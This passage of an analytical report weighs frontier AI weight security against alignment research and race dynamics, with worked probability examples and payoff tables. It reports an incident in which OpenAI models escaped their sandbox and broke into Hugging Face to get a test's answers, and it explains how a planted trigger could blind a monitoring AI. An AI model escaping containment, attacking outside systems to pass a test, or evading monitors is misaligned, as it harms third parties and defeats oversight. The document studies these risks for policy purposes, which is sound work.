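The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but attackers have breached technology companies. They got into Microsoft's email systems, and RAND cites an earlier case in which a criminal group stole Microsoft source code. In Operation Aurora, hackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies.

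The closest known case to theft of a frontier lab's research happened at OpenAI in 2023. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), an intruder got into an online forum where staff discussed the company's technology and took details of its designs. OpenAI reportedly told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times the following year. The intruder is not thought to have reached training data or algorithms.

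Reports from late 2026 describe weak defences rather than a known theft of weights. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put leading labs at about SL3 earlier in the year, so either that estimate was slightly too high or the assessors applied a stricter test. Neither result suggests that the labs could stop a state attacker. The Israeli news site ynet's article on the assessments, *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), adds that better protection could be very costly for the companies.

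The labs seem to take the threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes them recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Such experience is one of the things RAND expects at SL4, but a few hires are not enough to change how a company works.

The lack of known thefts could mean that nobody has managed to steal frontier weights, that no capable state has tried very hard, or that someone succeeded and the public never found out. How much it should change a person's mind depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose a person initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to 17% if they think the public would have had an 80% chance of learning about one, but only to 44% if they think the chance was 20%.

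Criminals and activists fit the first case because they would probably sell or publish the weights. A state fits the second because it would want to keep the theft secret from the lab, and the lab might not want to admit it either. So the record is fairly good evidence that the weights haven't spread widely, but poor evidence that no government has them.

The way Alibaba and Moonshot distilled Claude also suggests that they didn't have the latest model's weights at the time. According to Anthropic, they collected tens of millions of exchanges through its service. With the weights, they could have produced as many answers as they liked on their own chips, including the reasoning that Anthropic hides. This is weaker evidence about whether Chinese intelligence agencies had the weights, since they might not share a stolen model with companies that could give the theft away.

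The record is also weak evidence about the future. Until recently, stealing a frontier model may not have been worth an OC5 operation, since open models were only a few months behind. If a lab has never faced such an operation, its clean record doesn't show that it would survive one.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

The balance between thieves and labs may change as AI gets better at hacking. The July attack on Hugging Face is the clearest sign of what AI can do for an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were trying to get the solution to an internal hacking test. The attacking agent gained higher access rights and moved through the company's internal systems. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, which a thief with the weights could also do. Barry's *OpenAI accidentally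 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that Epoch AI had already expected this ability, based on expert assessments and benchmarks.

AI could also make insiders more dangerous. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that a lab's internal models could greatly increase the damage a malicious employee can do. One disgruntled engineer with a model that is good at hacking might then be as much of a threat as a criminal group.

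The best evidence on the defenders' side comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations that had access with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. Mosk counted the software flaws each disclosed per month in the six months before and after the launch. If the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, the difference between their changes is the effect of access.

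Disclosures by the organisations with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws a month for each organisation on top of an average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, by about 150%. Flaws credited to the organisations' own teams rose from about four a month to 32. Software makers still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

Attackers don't seem to have exploited the extra flaws. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure was 1.4% before the launch and then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the same organisations with 26 large non-Chinese firms. The share probably fell because the total grew. These organisations disclosed 377 flaws a month before the launch and 829 a month after it. In both periods, about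 6.5 of each month's flaws were exploited within three months, so the share exploited in that time fell from 1.7% to 0.8%.

The study shows that AI helped defenders find many more flaws, but it does not yet show that AI reduced attacks. Mosk calls the fall in the share of flaws exploited suggestive, not established, and the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. The main result also depends on which firms are used for comparison. Against the 26 non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40%, over a shorter period and with weaker statistical support.

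The result favours defenders partly because attackers didn't have Mythos Preview. The study therefore can't show what happens when both sides have equally good AI, as they may now that anyone can download GLM-5.3. Defenders may also find flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic's partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations.

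More secure software blocks only some of the ways a state could steal a lab's weights. It makes zero-days scarcer, which should hurt states that rely on stockpiles of them, and it could make the lab's own replacements for outside tools safer, but it doesn't stop an employee from taking a bribe. If software becomes much harder to break into, states may put more effort into recruiting staff. The experts disagreed most about what a state can do through recruitment, and AI has so far given defenders less help against it.

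A leading lab has one advantage over most defenders, because it can use its newest model to search its own systems for weaknesses before anyone else has a comparable model. The advantage lasts only as long as the lab's model is better at hacking than the attackers' best one. A state that steals the new model can use it to look for a way to steal the next one.

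## Whether alignment is a technical problem or a race problem

Even if a lab could stop every thief, its own model might still cause a catastrophe. How much security matters therefore depends partly on where someone thinks the danger comes from. People who worry about AI have two main answers.

On the technical view, nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI, so the first model powerful enough to escape human control is dangerous wherever it runs, including on its developer's well-guarded servers. People who hold this view mostly want discoveries about alignment, or a halt until someone makes them. On the race view, a developer could align such a model with enough care and time, and the danger comes from competitors who skip that work. People who hold this view want careful developers to have more time, which a theft takes away.

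MIRI, the non-profit that published *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, holds the technical view. Two of its leaders called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that covers careful builders as well as careless ones. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open models wouldn't be ruining a situation that the big companies had under control. The technical view also explains why some people worry about models that no customer has used, as METR does in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

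Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expressed a version of the race view in an early email (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. A theft would help the same person, though Sutskever was writing about openness.

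### Safety cost

The two views differ mainly over the speed or performance a developer gives up to make its AI safe, which many writers call the alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements, and the other is to reduce it through research.

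If a safe model were as quick to build and as capable as an unsafe one, even a careless company would have little reason to skip the safety work. At the other extreme, developers know how to build unsafe AI but can't build a safe version with any amount of extra time or money. The technical view is that AI development is near this second extreme, at least for now. The race view is that it is somewhere in between, with the burden of making a model safe large enough to tempt a company to skip the work but small enough for a careful company to accept.

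quevivasbien, in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, summarises a mathematical model of such a race, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. Each developer splits its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. The model assumes that money can buy safety, which is what people with the technical view doubt.

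Security helps a developer make time for safety work, because a lab with a protected lead can do that work and still be ahead. It does little to reduce the time the work takes, and can add to it by slowing down safety research.

### Whether today's models can settle the dispute

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some of the best recent evidence on how well labs can steer their models, and both sides can use it. The models escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, through an unknown flaw in the software that fetched outside packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their hacking test. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI attributed their behaviour to an extreme focus on solving the test.

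People who see alignment as a technical problem would stress that a leading lab had trained models that would break into a company to pass a test, while people who see it as a race problem would stress that OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and left its usual deployment safeguards off. A more careful lab could probably have stopped the attack by monitoring the models live or by using machines with no route to the internet. That is a reason to think labs can contain today's models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could align a model clever enough to evade the monitoring.

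Some people think current models can't settle the question. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that today's language models may work very differently inside from artificial general intelligence. It compares drawing conclusions about AGI from them to studying the hand-written game bots of the 2000s and expecting the findings to apply to language models. If this is right, people can't cite current models' good behaviour as evidence for the race view or their bad behaviour as evidence for the technical view.

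The argument seems too strong for the models that matter most to this ranking. If automated AI researchers arrive within a few years, labs will probably build them by extending current methods, so we should be able to learn something about them from today's failures. The argument is more convincing for whatever those researchers go on to build. So a reasonable person could still be unsure how hard alignment is, and would need to know how much security is worth at each level of difficulty.

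### Four levels of difficulty

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead of a careless thief and would spend the whole lead on safety. Whether a real leader would do so is a separate belief. The table shows how the effect of a theft depends on how much safety work is needed.

| Alignment is | Safety work needed | After 12 protected months | If a thief takes the model on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
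| Out of reach | No known amount is enough | The leader still has no safe model | Two groups have an unsafe model instead of one |
| Achievable with years | 36 months | The leader has done a third of the work | The thief can run the model before anyone has made it safe |
| Achievable with months | 6 months | The leader has had a safe model for six months | The thief can run an unsafe model six months before the leader has a safe one |
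| Easy | Almost none | The leader has had a safe model throughout | The thief has a model that reliably obeys the thief |

If alignment is out of reach, a protected year does little to prevent a disaster, because v in the formula, the cut in risk from each month spent on safety, is close to zero. If a lab recognised the danger and locked its model away, security would keep a thief from running it, but other developers would soon build their own. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%. Someone who thinks alignment is out of reach should probably rank an international halt above lab security. But security would become more valuable if governments agreed to a halt, because anyone who wanted to break the agreement could start by stealing a shelved model.

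If alignment takes years, a one-year lead is too short unless a treaty extends it or AI speeds up the safety work. At twice the normal pace, 36 months of work would take 18 months, which is still too long. At five times the pace, it would take just over seven months, which fits within the lead. But the leader would have to use a model it had not yet aligned to help work out how to align it, and checking the model's work would take up some of the time saved. In this case, security is worth a lot to someone who expects a treaty or a large speed-up, and much less to someone who expects neither.

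Security does most to prevent misalignment if alignment takes months. The leader can then finish the work within its lead, but a theft on the first day would let the thief run the model before the work is done. Protection remains useful after the sixth month because the leader can use its safe model to prepare for less careful developers, and a theft would cut that preparation short. Alexander similarly argues that if the best closed models were aligned, they would have about six months to warn people and plan before dangerous open models caught up. He also expects the balance between attack and defence to favour people after that.

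If alignment is easy, the leader needs little extra time to make its model safe. Security then matters because it limits misuse and affects who holds power, both of which the formula counts under h, the harm from extra holders. Easy alignment can increase this harm, because the method works for thieves too, and a dictator with a stolen model would have an obedient workforce.

Easy alignment also doesn't guarantee that several owners of AI will get along. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* considers AIs that each serve some human and compete on that person's behalf. War and competition could use up everything extra the AIs produce. Better security would mean fewer competitors, each with more power. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one fears conflict or monopoly more.

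Most people are unsure which row of the table is right, so v depends on how they spread their probability across the rows. Suppose finishing the safety work would prevent the catastrophe. Someone who thinks the work is equally likely to take any time up to two years gives a protected year a 50% chance of being long enough, which removes about four percentage points of risk per month. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to take any time up to ten years gives it a 10% chance, or less than one point per month. For someone who thinks the work will take at least ten years, the protected year achieves nothing by itself.

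But a low v doesn't necessarily put alignment research ahead of security. Jeffrey Ladish argued in his 2024 talk that protecting weights, unlike alignment, requires no new fundamental science, and called it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. Someone who thinks alignment needs a discovery that more money won't speed up might expect a million dollars to do more good in security engineering, even if security addresses a smaller part of the danger. Funding alignment research usually makes more sense for someone who thinks the field has many promising ideas and too few people to test them.

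### Which safety measures survive a theft

One argument puts security above almost everything else. It holds that if the leading lab can't keep critical models (those capable of causing a catastrophe) from people who would deploy them carelessly, then hardly any other safety work matters. The reason is that a thief can leave behind or undo most of the measures that make a model safe. The developer's filters and the model's trained refusals both fail in this way. Other measures differ in how well they survive:

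- Control techniques stay behind with the developer. These are ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted AI check everything it does.
- Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, is in the weights and may be harder to reverse than refusals.
- Alignment is in the weights too. A thief might change whom the model serves, but has little reason to give it hidden aims of its own.

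A paper by Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and others describes a similar problem with models that developers publish. It lists 16 open technical challenges and finds little research on safety tools designed for such models. A model that stays safe if stolen is therefore harder to build than one that is safe for its developer to deploy, because its safety has to withstand whatever the thief does.

A lab that can't align its model might still get useful work from it for a while by checking its actions closely. A thief who stole the weights would get a misaligned AI without the lab's precautions, which were all that held it back. Someone who takes the technical view and thinks alignment is out of reach but control is workable should therefore value security more than the first row of the table suggests.

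An attacker can also defeat control without taking the weights. If the attacker plants a hidden trigger in the data used to train the monitoring AI, the monitor may ignore the actions it should catch, leaving the misaligned model free to take them. An aligned model could also be vulnerable, because its developer would probably watch it less closely. Turning one running copy against its developer might be much easier than stealing terabytes of weights. Anyone who relies on control should therefore want much of the security budget spent on preventing tampering.

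### Whether anything else matters after a leak

The claim that hardly anything else matters is too strong, partly because other problems, including a failure to align the leader's own model, could each cause a disaster by themselves. Let a be the chance that the leader's model causes a catastrophe, and b the chance that a leak does. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − a) × (1 − b).

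Suppose the leader's risk, a, is 50% and the leak's risk, b, is 80%, so the chance of avoiding both is 10%. Halving the leader's risk raises that chance to 15%, halving the leak's risk raises it to 30%, and halving both raises it to 45%. If b were 100%, no amount of alignment work on the leader's model would help, and the claim would be right. Security work wouldn't help either if a were 100%. Between those extremes, progress on one problem makes progress on the other more valuable.

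A second objection is that the main danger comes from whoever first trains a model above some capability threshold, and a thief will always be behind. But a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends. The objection is stronger if the first developer would immediately run the model recklessly, because the thief then adds risk to a situation that is already bad.

A related objection makes this more precise. If none of the companies likely to build such AI will do anything except scale up as fast as they can, then one more reckless holder gives the world another chance to fail but doesn't greatly change the odds. Suppose n developers already have such models, and each has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe. Another holder with the same chance increases the total risk by:

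q × (1 − q)ⁿ

With three existing developers, the increase is about 1 percentage point if q is 1%, 10.5 points if q is 25%, and less than 0.1 points if q is 90%. The extra holder matters most when each developer has a moderate chance of failing. This supports the table's pattern without relying on how the leader uses its lead. If the developers would all fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a shared method, the extra holder adds less than the formula gives.

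The result changes if the thief is much more careless than the leader. If a single careful leader has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the thief has a 50% chance, the theft raises the total risk from 5% to 52.5%. So this objection should convince someone who expects the people running the leading labs to be as reckless as a thief, but its force depends on that belief.

A third objection is that careful developers could still win even after dangerous copies spread. If they start with most of the world's computing power and making AI safe puts them at little disadvantage, they can use aligned AI to compete with the dangerous copies and defend against them. Stolen weights don't come with chips, so a theft by itself wouldn't remove the developers' lead in computing power.

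How long the advantage lasts depends on how much safety work slows growth. Suppose careful developers start with nine times the thief's computing power, and the thief's power doubles every six months. If safety work makes the careful developers' power double every seven and a half months, they stay ahead for nearly eight years. If it doubles only every 12 months, they stay ahead for just over three. Even while they are ahead, they may not have enough computing power to defend against the thief. If it takes ten units of defence to stop one unit of attack, a ninefold advantage is too small from the start.

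A narrower version of the claim holds. Safety work that depends on the developer's own servers, staff and monitoring doesn't protect anyone from a stolen copy of the model, so a lab that relies on such measures also needs strong security. Alignment and unlearning can still do some good after a leak, as can defences that the rest of the world builds.

### How strict security slows safety research

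Security strong enough to stop attacks by a state would slow both safety research and capabilities research, and it might slow safety research more. Researchers have no general theory of how advanced AI behaves, so they learn mostly by testing the most capable model available, training it in different ways and looking for holes in their own safeguards. Work on monitoring and control particularly needs wide access to the newest models, but theft becomes easier as a lab gives access to more people and allows more kinds of experiment.

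The obstacles would be practical. Researchers would wait for permission to run experiments or install tools. They might be unable to take detailed results out of the secure area, because the data could reveal something about the weights. This would especially hinder interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers might also have to work without the newest model as an assistant, a loss that would grow as models approached the ability of human researchers.

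Slowing safety research to improve security is worthwhile if the lab can expect to gain more research time than it loses. Suppose a lab has a 12-month lead and a 50% chance of losing it to a theft on the first day. On average, it gets six months for safety research. A security programme that cuts the chance of theft to 10% raises the average to 10.8 months. If the programme also slows safety research by 20%, the lab does as much research in that time as it would in 8.6 months at full speed, a gain of 2.6 months. The lab would break even if the slowdown were 44%. If the programme instead cut the chance of theft from 20% to 4%, the lab would break even at a slowdown of only 17%.

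The timing of the restrictions also matters. If the lab in the first case adopts them a year before it has the important model, it loses another 2.4 months of research and keeps almost none of the gain.

People who hold the technical view should worry most about security slowing research, because they think the world is short of discoveries about alignment. Making those discoveries probably requires many researchers to try many ideas, most of which will fail, and every delay reduces the number they can try. On the race view, the lab already knows roughly what to do and needs time to do it. A small, carefully vetted team might manage that inside a secure building. Even among people who think alignment is unsolved, the delays matter less to those who think no research will succeed in time.

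Researchers could do some of their work on open-weight models, which Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors say allow more open research and testing. Whether these models are good substitutes for the newest one depends on what makes the newest one informative. If the important behaviour appears gradually, a model a few months behind may be good enough. If researchers can learn almost nothing about artificial general intelligence from today's models, as one side of the earlier dispute argues, they would lose little by working on open models now. But researchers would need access most when the first such system existed, which is also when a lab would want the strictest security.

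Outside evaluators face the same problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a tension between giving evaluators enough access to test a private model properly and keeping the model secure. This tension makes many developers hesitant to grant deep access. A lab that tightens security without arranging access for evaluators may therefore become harder for anyone else to check.

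Labs can reduce these burdens by choosing security measures that restrict copying the model more than using it. The interfaces Brundage wants, which let staff work with a model without being able to copy it, would help safety researchers as much as anyone. A lab could also give safety teams priority for approvals and places in the secure area. Someone who holds the technical view has good reason to fund such measures first, and to be wary of a programme that protects the weights mainly by keeping researchers away from the model.

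Some security measures also help safety directly. The models that attacked Hugging Face got out through software connecting their sandbox to the outside world, and a network with no outside connection would have closed that route. Someone who thinks the leader's own model is the main danger may find containing it a better reason to pay for such a network than preventing theft.

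## Whether better security slows the race or speeds it up

A security programme can come too late, stop too few thieves or slow down research. It could also change how hard rivals compete. If tighter security makes other developers hurry, it could raise the risk of catastrophe even while it prevents thefts. Security that leads them to slow down has a benefit beyond the thefts it prevents. This effect is part of c in the formula, the costs of security, which becomes negative if security slows the race enough.

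Suppose a security programme halves a 50% chance of theft, and a theft would add eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The programme then lowers that risk by two points. If it also provokes a faster race that adds three points, the risk ends up one point higher than without the programme. If it instead slows the race and removes another point, the total reduction is three points. The effect on the race matters even if nobody would have stolen anything, because a rival may speed up out of fear of what a closed lab is building.

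### How security could feed a race

Two governments might each expect advanced AI to give its owner military dominance. If either could copy the other's model within weeks, the winner would soon lose its advantage, so neither would have much reason to take big risks to finish first. Strong security lets the winner keep its advantage for longer, because the loser can't catch up by stealing. This makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so both governments have more reason to skip safety work that takes time.

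Formal models of races support part of this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Armstrong and co-authors showing how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A rival that falls behind because of better security might do the same, though people playing a simplified game are weak evidence of how governments would behave.

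Other evidence suggests that better security might instead slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. A theft can create another serious competitor, so preventing it might reduce the pressure to hurry. The finding applies only loosely to theft, because a thief brings its own resources instead of taking a share of the leader's.

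*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and is likely to promote secrecy. Secrecy among labs in a fast race is therefore not proof that secrecy causes racing.

The incentive argument probably applies less to companies than to governments. Labs have kept building better models even though few experts would trust their defences against a top state operation, so the threat of theft doesn't seem to deter them much. They can earn money from a model even if a foreign intelligence service has a copy. A government that wants AI mainly to gain an advantage over another has more reason to care whether the advantage will last. But it would have to believe that the security works, and RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether it does.

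### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

Security may also make a rival's progress harder to see. This worry came up on the online forum LessWrong after Trevor Levin (tlevin) proposed two core requirements for AI models that could greatly speed up research. Developers should be transparent about such models, by telling the public they exist and letting outside researchers test them, and should prevent their theft. He feared that a theft would put several developers under enormous pressure to rush.

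A user called habryka questioned the second requirement. He thought the race might get worse if a country worries that its competitor has a decisive model and can't check by stealing it. He guessed that things would be most stable if the major nations could all use one another's models. He also thought developers would be less tempted to sprint if opponents could catch up almost immediately, but he considered this a smaller benefit than being able to check. He was unsure whether protecting models from theft would make the race better or worse overall.

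habryka's comparison was with nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries are equally matched, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, both will invest more as a precaution. Each then sees the other investing more, and both increase their spending again. If they could count each other's weapons, they could stop.

Levin replied that a country can count a rival's weapons without acquiring them, but stealing an AI model to inspect it gives the thief the model. A model that does research also helps its owner build the next one, which a warhead hardly does. Once a country has several thousand warheads, a few more add almost nothing, but a country that stops improving its AI might give its opponent a huge advantage.

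One suggestion in the thread was to let rivals use a model through a restricted connection without giving them the weights. habryka answered that a rival couldn't easily tell whether it was using the developer's best model or a deliberately weakened one. Trager (2025) similarly argues in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* that a developer can question a system it fully controls, while an outside verifier faces all the same technical difficulties and also has to trust signals from whoever runs the system. Access to a model can therefore prove that a rival has at least a certain capability, but not that it has nothing better.

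A mathematical model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) supports the concern about hidden progress. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

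Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that secretly breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If the rival takes six months to notice rather than one, the cheating firm gains five more months of progress.

The same model also gives some support to Levin. In its restrained outcome, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until the safe level or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh don't include theft, but it would presumably cut that pause short by letting the rival catch up at once. In the model, the tied firms would then both pause if they were only a little beyond the safe level, and race if they were far beyond it.

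Seeing a rival's progress can lead a lab to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the lab has made progress. If dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of a lead, and the competitor could still overtake the lab, it will sometimes speed up. Labs with more advanced projects have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

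Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI expanded its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity users shortly afterwards, though we can't establish from public records that the announcement caused the expansion. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem about fluids, is a clearer case. The company reported starting a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Neither response required stolen weights, so good weight security would not have prevented either.

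Ding doesn't conclude that labs should keep quiet. If a lab's only reward for warning people is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will speak only when the warning reduces overall risk, even after accounting for any speedup by a rival. A confidential reporting channel can also make a rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

These arguments concern knowledge of what a model can do, not possession of its weights. A limit on outgoing data can stop a thief from copying terabytes, but it doesn't hide the model's existence, and a spy can report in one sentence that a lab has automated its research. Someone who accepts habryka's worry therefore has more reason to object to secrecy about capabilities than to protection of the weights, and could support guarding the weights while giving rival governments regular evidence of progress.

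### What a theft does to the leader's spare time

Levin used an example to argue that theft makes racing worse. In it, country or company X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research, and expects to need two more steps of four months each to reach something close to superintelligence. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take Y 20 months even with X's model. Without X's model, Y would need about 18 months to build a comparable one (with an 80% chance of it taking between 12 and 24 months).

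Neither side knows exactly how long the steps will take. X thinks each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months and each of Y's will take 5 to 80. Levin says that if Y has the weights, X must allow for Y reaching superintelligence in as little as 5 months. If Y doesn't have them, it would first need at least 12 months to build a comparable system, so X can count on 17 months.

But the five months cover only one of Y's two steps. If both steps went as fast as X fears, Y would need 10 months with the weights and 22 without them. The table shows how this changes X's position.

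| | Y has the weights | Y doesn't have them |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest Y finishes, in Levin's count | 5 months | 17 months |
| Earliest Y finishes, counting both steps | 10 months | 22 months |
| Time X can spare if its own two steps take 8 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| Time X can spare if they take 16 months | None (6 months short) | 6 months |
| Computing X can spend on safety and still finish by Y's earliest date | 20% | 64% |

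The last three rows use the corrected dates. The bottom row also assumes, as Levin's example does, that progress is proportional to computing power, and that X would need eight months if it spent nothing on safety.

The correction weakens the claim that a theft would force X to sprint, though the benefit of security is still 12 months. On Levin's figures, Y might finish three months before X even if X went at its expected full speed. On the corrected figures, X at that speed would finish two months before Y's earliest date. X would still have reason to worry, because its own steps might be slow, but Y would win only if it were lucky where X wasn't. If the steps turn out to be easy, they will probably be easy for both, and X will still have five times the computing power.

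The 12 months are an assumption, and the evidence on leads suggests a smaller number. Chinese developers have trailed the best public models by an average of seven months since 2023, and by only about three in late 2026. If Y needed four months to build its own version, security would give X four extra months instead of 12. The gap could be longer for a model that X has never released.

X would also have to use the extra time well. Levin hoped it would put more than half its computing into safety, negotiate with Y, and develop ways for each side to check the other's promises. He was much more worried about a leader that worked in secret and tried to seize power. He also described when his argument would fail. Having more AI projects may be better if misalignment is unlikely, the main danger is a coup or invasion, and a small lead isn't decisive. And if the last step to a catastrophic model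 takes a great deal of computing, stealing the earlier model matters less.

### When the theft comes before the security

Another commenter in the thread thought the real choice was when extreme security would arrive. In their example, a lab with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold. The lab builds it mainly for commercial reasons, so the risk of theft doesn't hold it back. China steals the model immediately, and the US government then locks down the lab. Later models are secure, but the United States now has to race to stay ahead of China, whose research the stolen model has sped up. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger negotiating position.

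Levin's corrected figures help show why racing could be so bad if X tightens security only after Y has stolen a model. If security comes first, Y is at least 22 months from superintelligence and X has time to spare. If security never comes, Y can take each new model as X finishes it, so X gains little by sprinting. But if Y steals the first model and X then locks down, Y could reach superintelligence in 10 months, and X alone will have whatever it builds next. X then has a close rival and much to gain by sprinting, and each side can see less of the other than before.

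*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses a similar scenario, in which a model called "Agent-2" leaks to a foreign power, setting off a rush to copy and scale it. It also argues that geopolitical competition brings tighter controls, while mistrust keeps the two sides from verifying each other's behaviour. Scenarios like these show how such a race could start but are not evidence of how likely it is.

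Theft followed by a lockdown may speed up the race more than any other sequence, but it is not necessarily the worst outcome overall. If X never secured its models, Y and any other group able to steal them would have superintelligence as soon as X did. Even after Y has stolen the first model, X may still be right to protect the next one. The effect on the race is therefore a reason to put security in place sooner.

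However, this argument is hard to use in favour of SL5. In the worked example based on OpenAI's target, an automated AI researcher arrives in March 2028 and SL5 in June 2029. A lab on that schedule would be exposed for 15 months and then lock down, the order the commenter feared. Someone who finds the argument convincing should therefore put more weight on measures that a lab could finish before March 2028, even if a top state operation might defeat them. They should value an SL5 programme much less if it seems likely to finish shortly after the first theft.

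The commenter doubted that a lab without strong security would stop work to install it, especially on short timelines. Such a pause would slow the race, but it might come too early, before the lab has the powerful model that would make safety work most productive.

### A payoff table for the two effects

A simple game can show when the larger prize outweighs the extra time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a standard account of why states would race. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

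They then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because racing makes catastrophes more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because a rival could steal the winner's model or sabotage its project. They raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when neither side races, to reflect what cooperation and deterrence could achieve. With these changes, racing is no longer always better, and each side does best if both hold back.

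Strong security would partly undo the second change, because a state that raced alone could keep what it won. If neither side gains much from cooperation, so that mutual restraint is still worth only 3, raising the payoff for racing alone back to 4 makes racing the better choice whatever the other side does. If mutual restraint is worth 5, it can still hold when racing alone is worth 4, but it becomes more fragile.

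To see how fragile, let N be a side's payoff when neither races, A its payoff for racing alone, L its payoff when only the other side races, and B its payoff when both race. If N is greater than A and B is greater than L, racing pays when the chance that the other side will race is above:

(N − A) ÷ ((N − A) + (B − L))

The first row below uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers. The other rows are invented variations on them.

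| Case | N | A | L | B | Racing pays if the chance that the other side races is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side can steal | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Leader, if security only makes winning worth more | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Leader, if security also makes waiting safer | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 83% |
| Rival, if security makes losing worse | 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Leader, if cooperation is worth little | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | Always |

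The third row shows the effect of Levin's extra months. A leader that holds back while its rival races is in less danger if the rival can't take its model, so L rises from 0 to 0.8. The leader will then race only if it is very confident that the rival will. The second and fourth rows show the incentive argument, with each side needing less suspicion of the other to justify racing.

Security discourages the leader from racing if it reduces the penalty for waiting (B − L) by a larger proportion than the advantage of mutual restraint (N − A). In the third row, it cuts the penalty by 80% and the advantage by 50%, so it discourages racing. But security might also help the leader if both sides race. If B rose from 1 to 1.5 in that row, the threshold would drop to 59%, below its starting value.

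As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, the payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates. The table is more useful for showing that security can push the two sides in opposite directions. Better security may let a leader relax while frightening the rival it locks out. If the leader then sees the rival speed up, the leader may start racing too.

The last row is a reason not to expect too much from security. A government that thinks dominance is worth more than any deal will race whether or not its models are secure. Treaties and ways to verify them could do more to change its mind than better security.

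### Deterrence by sabotage

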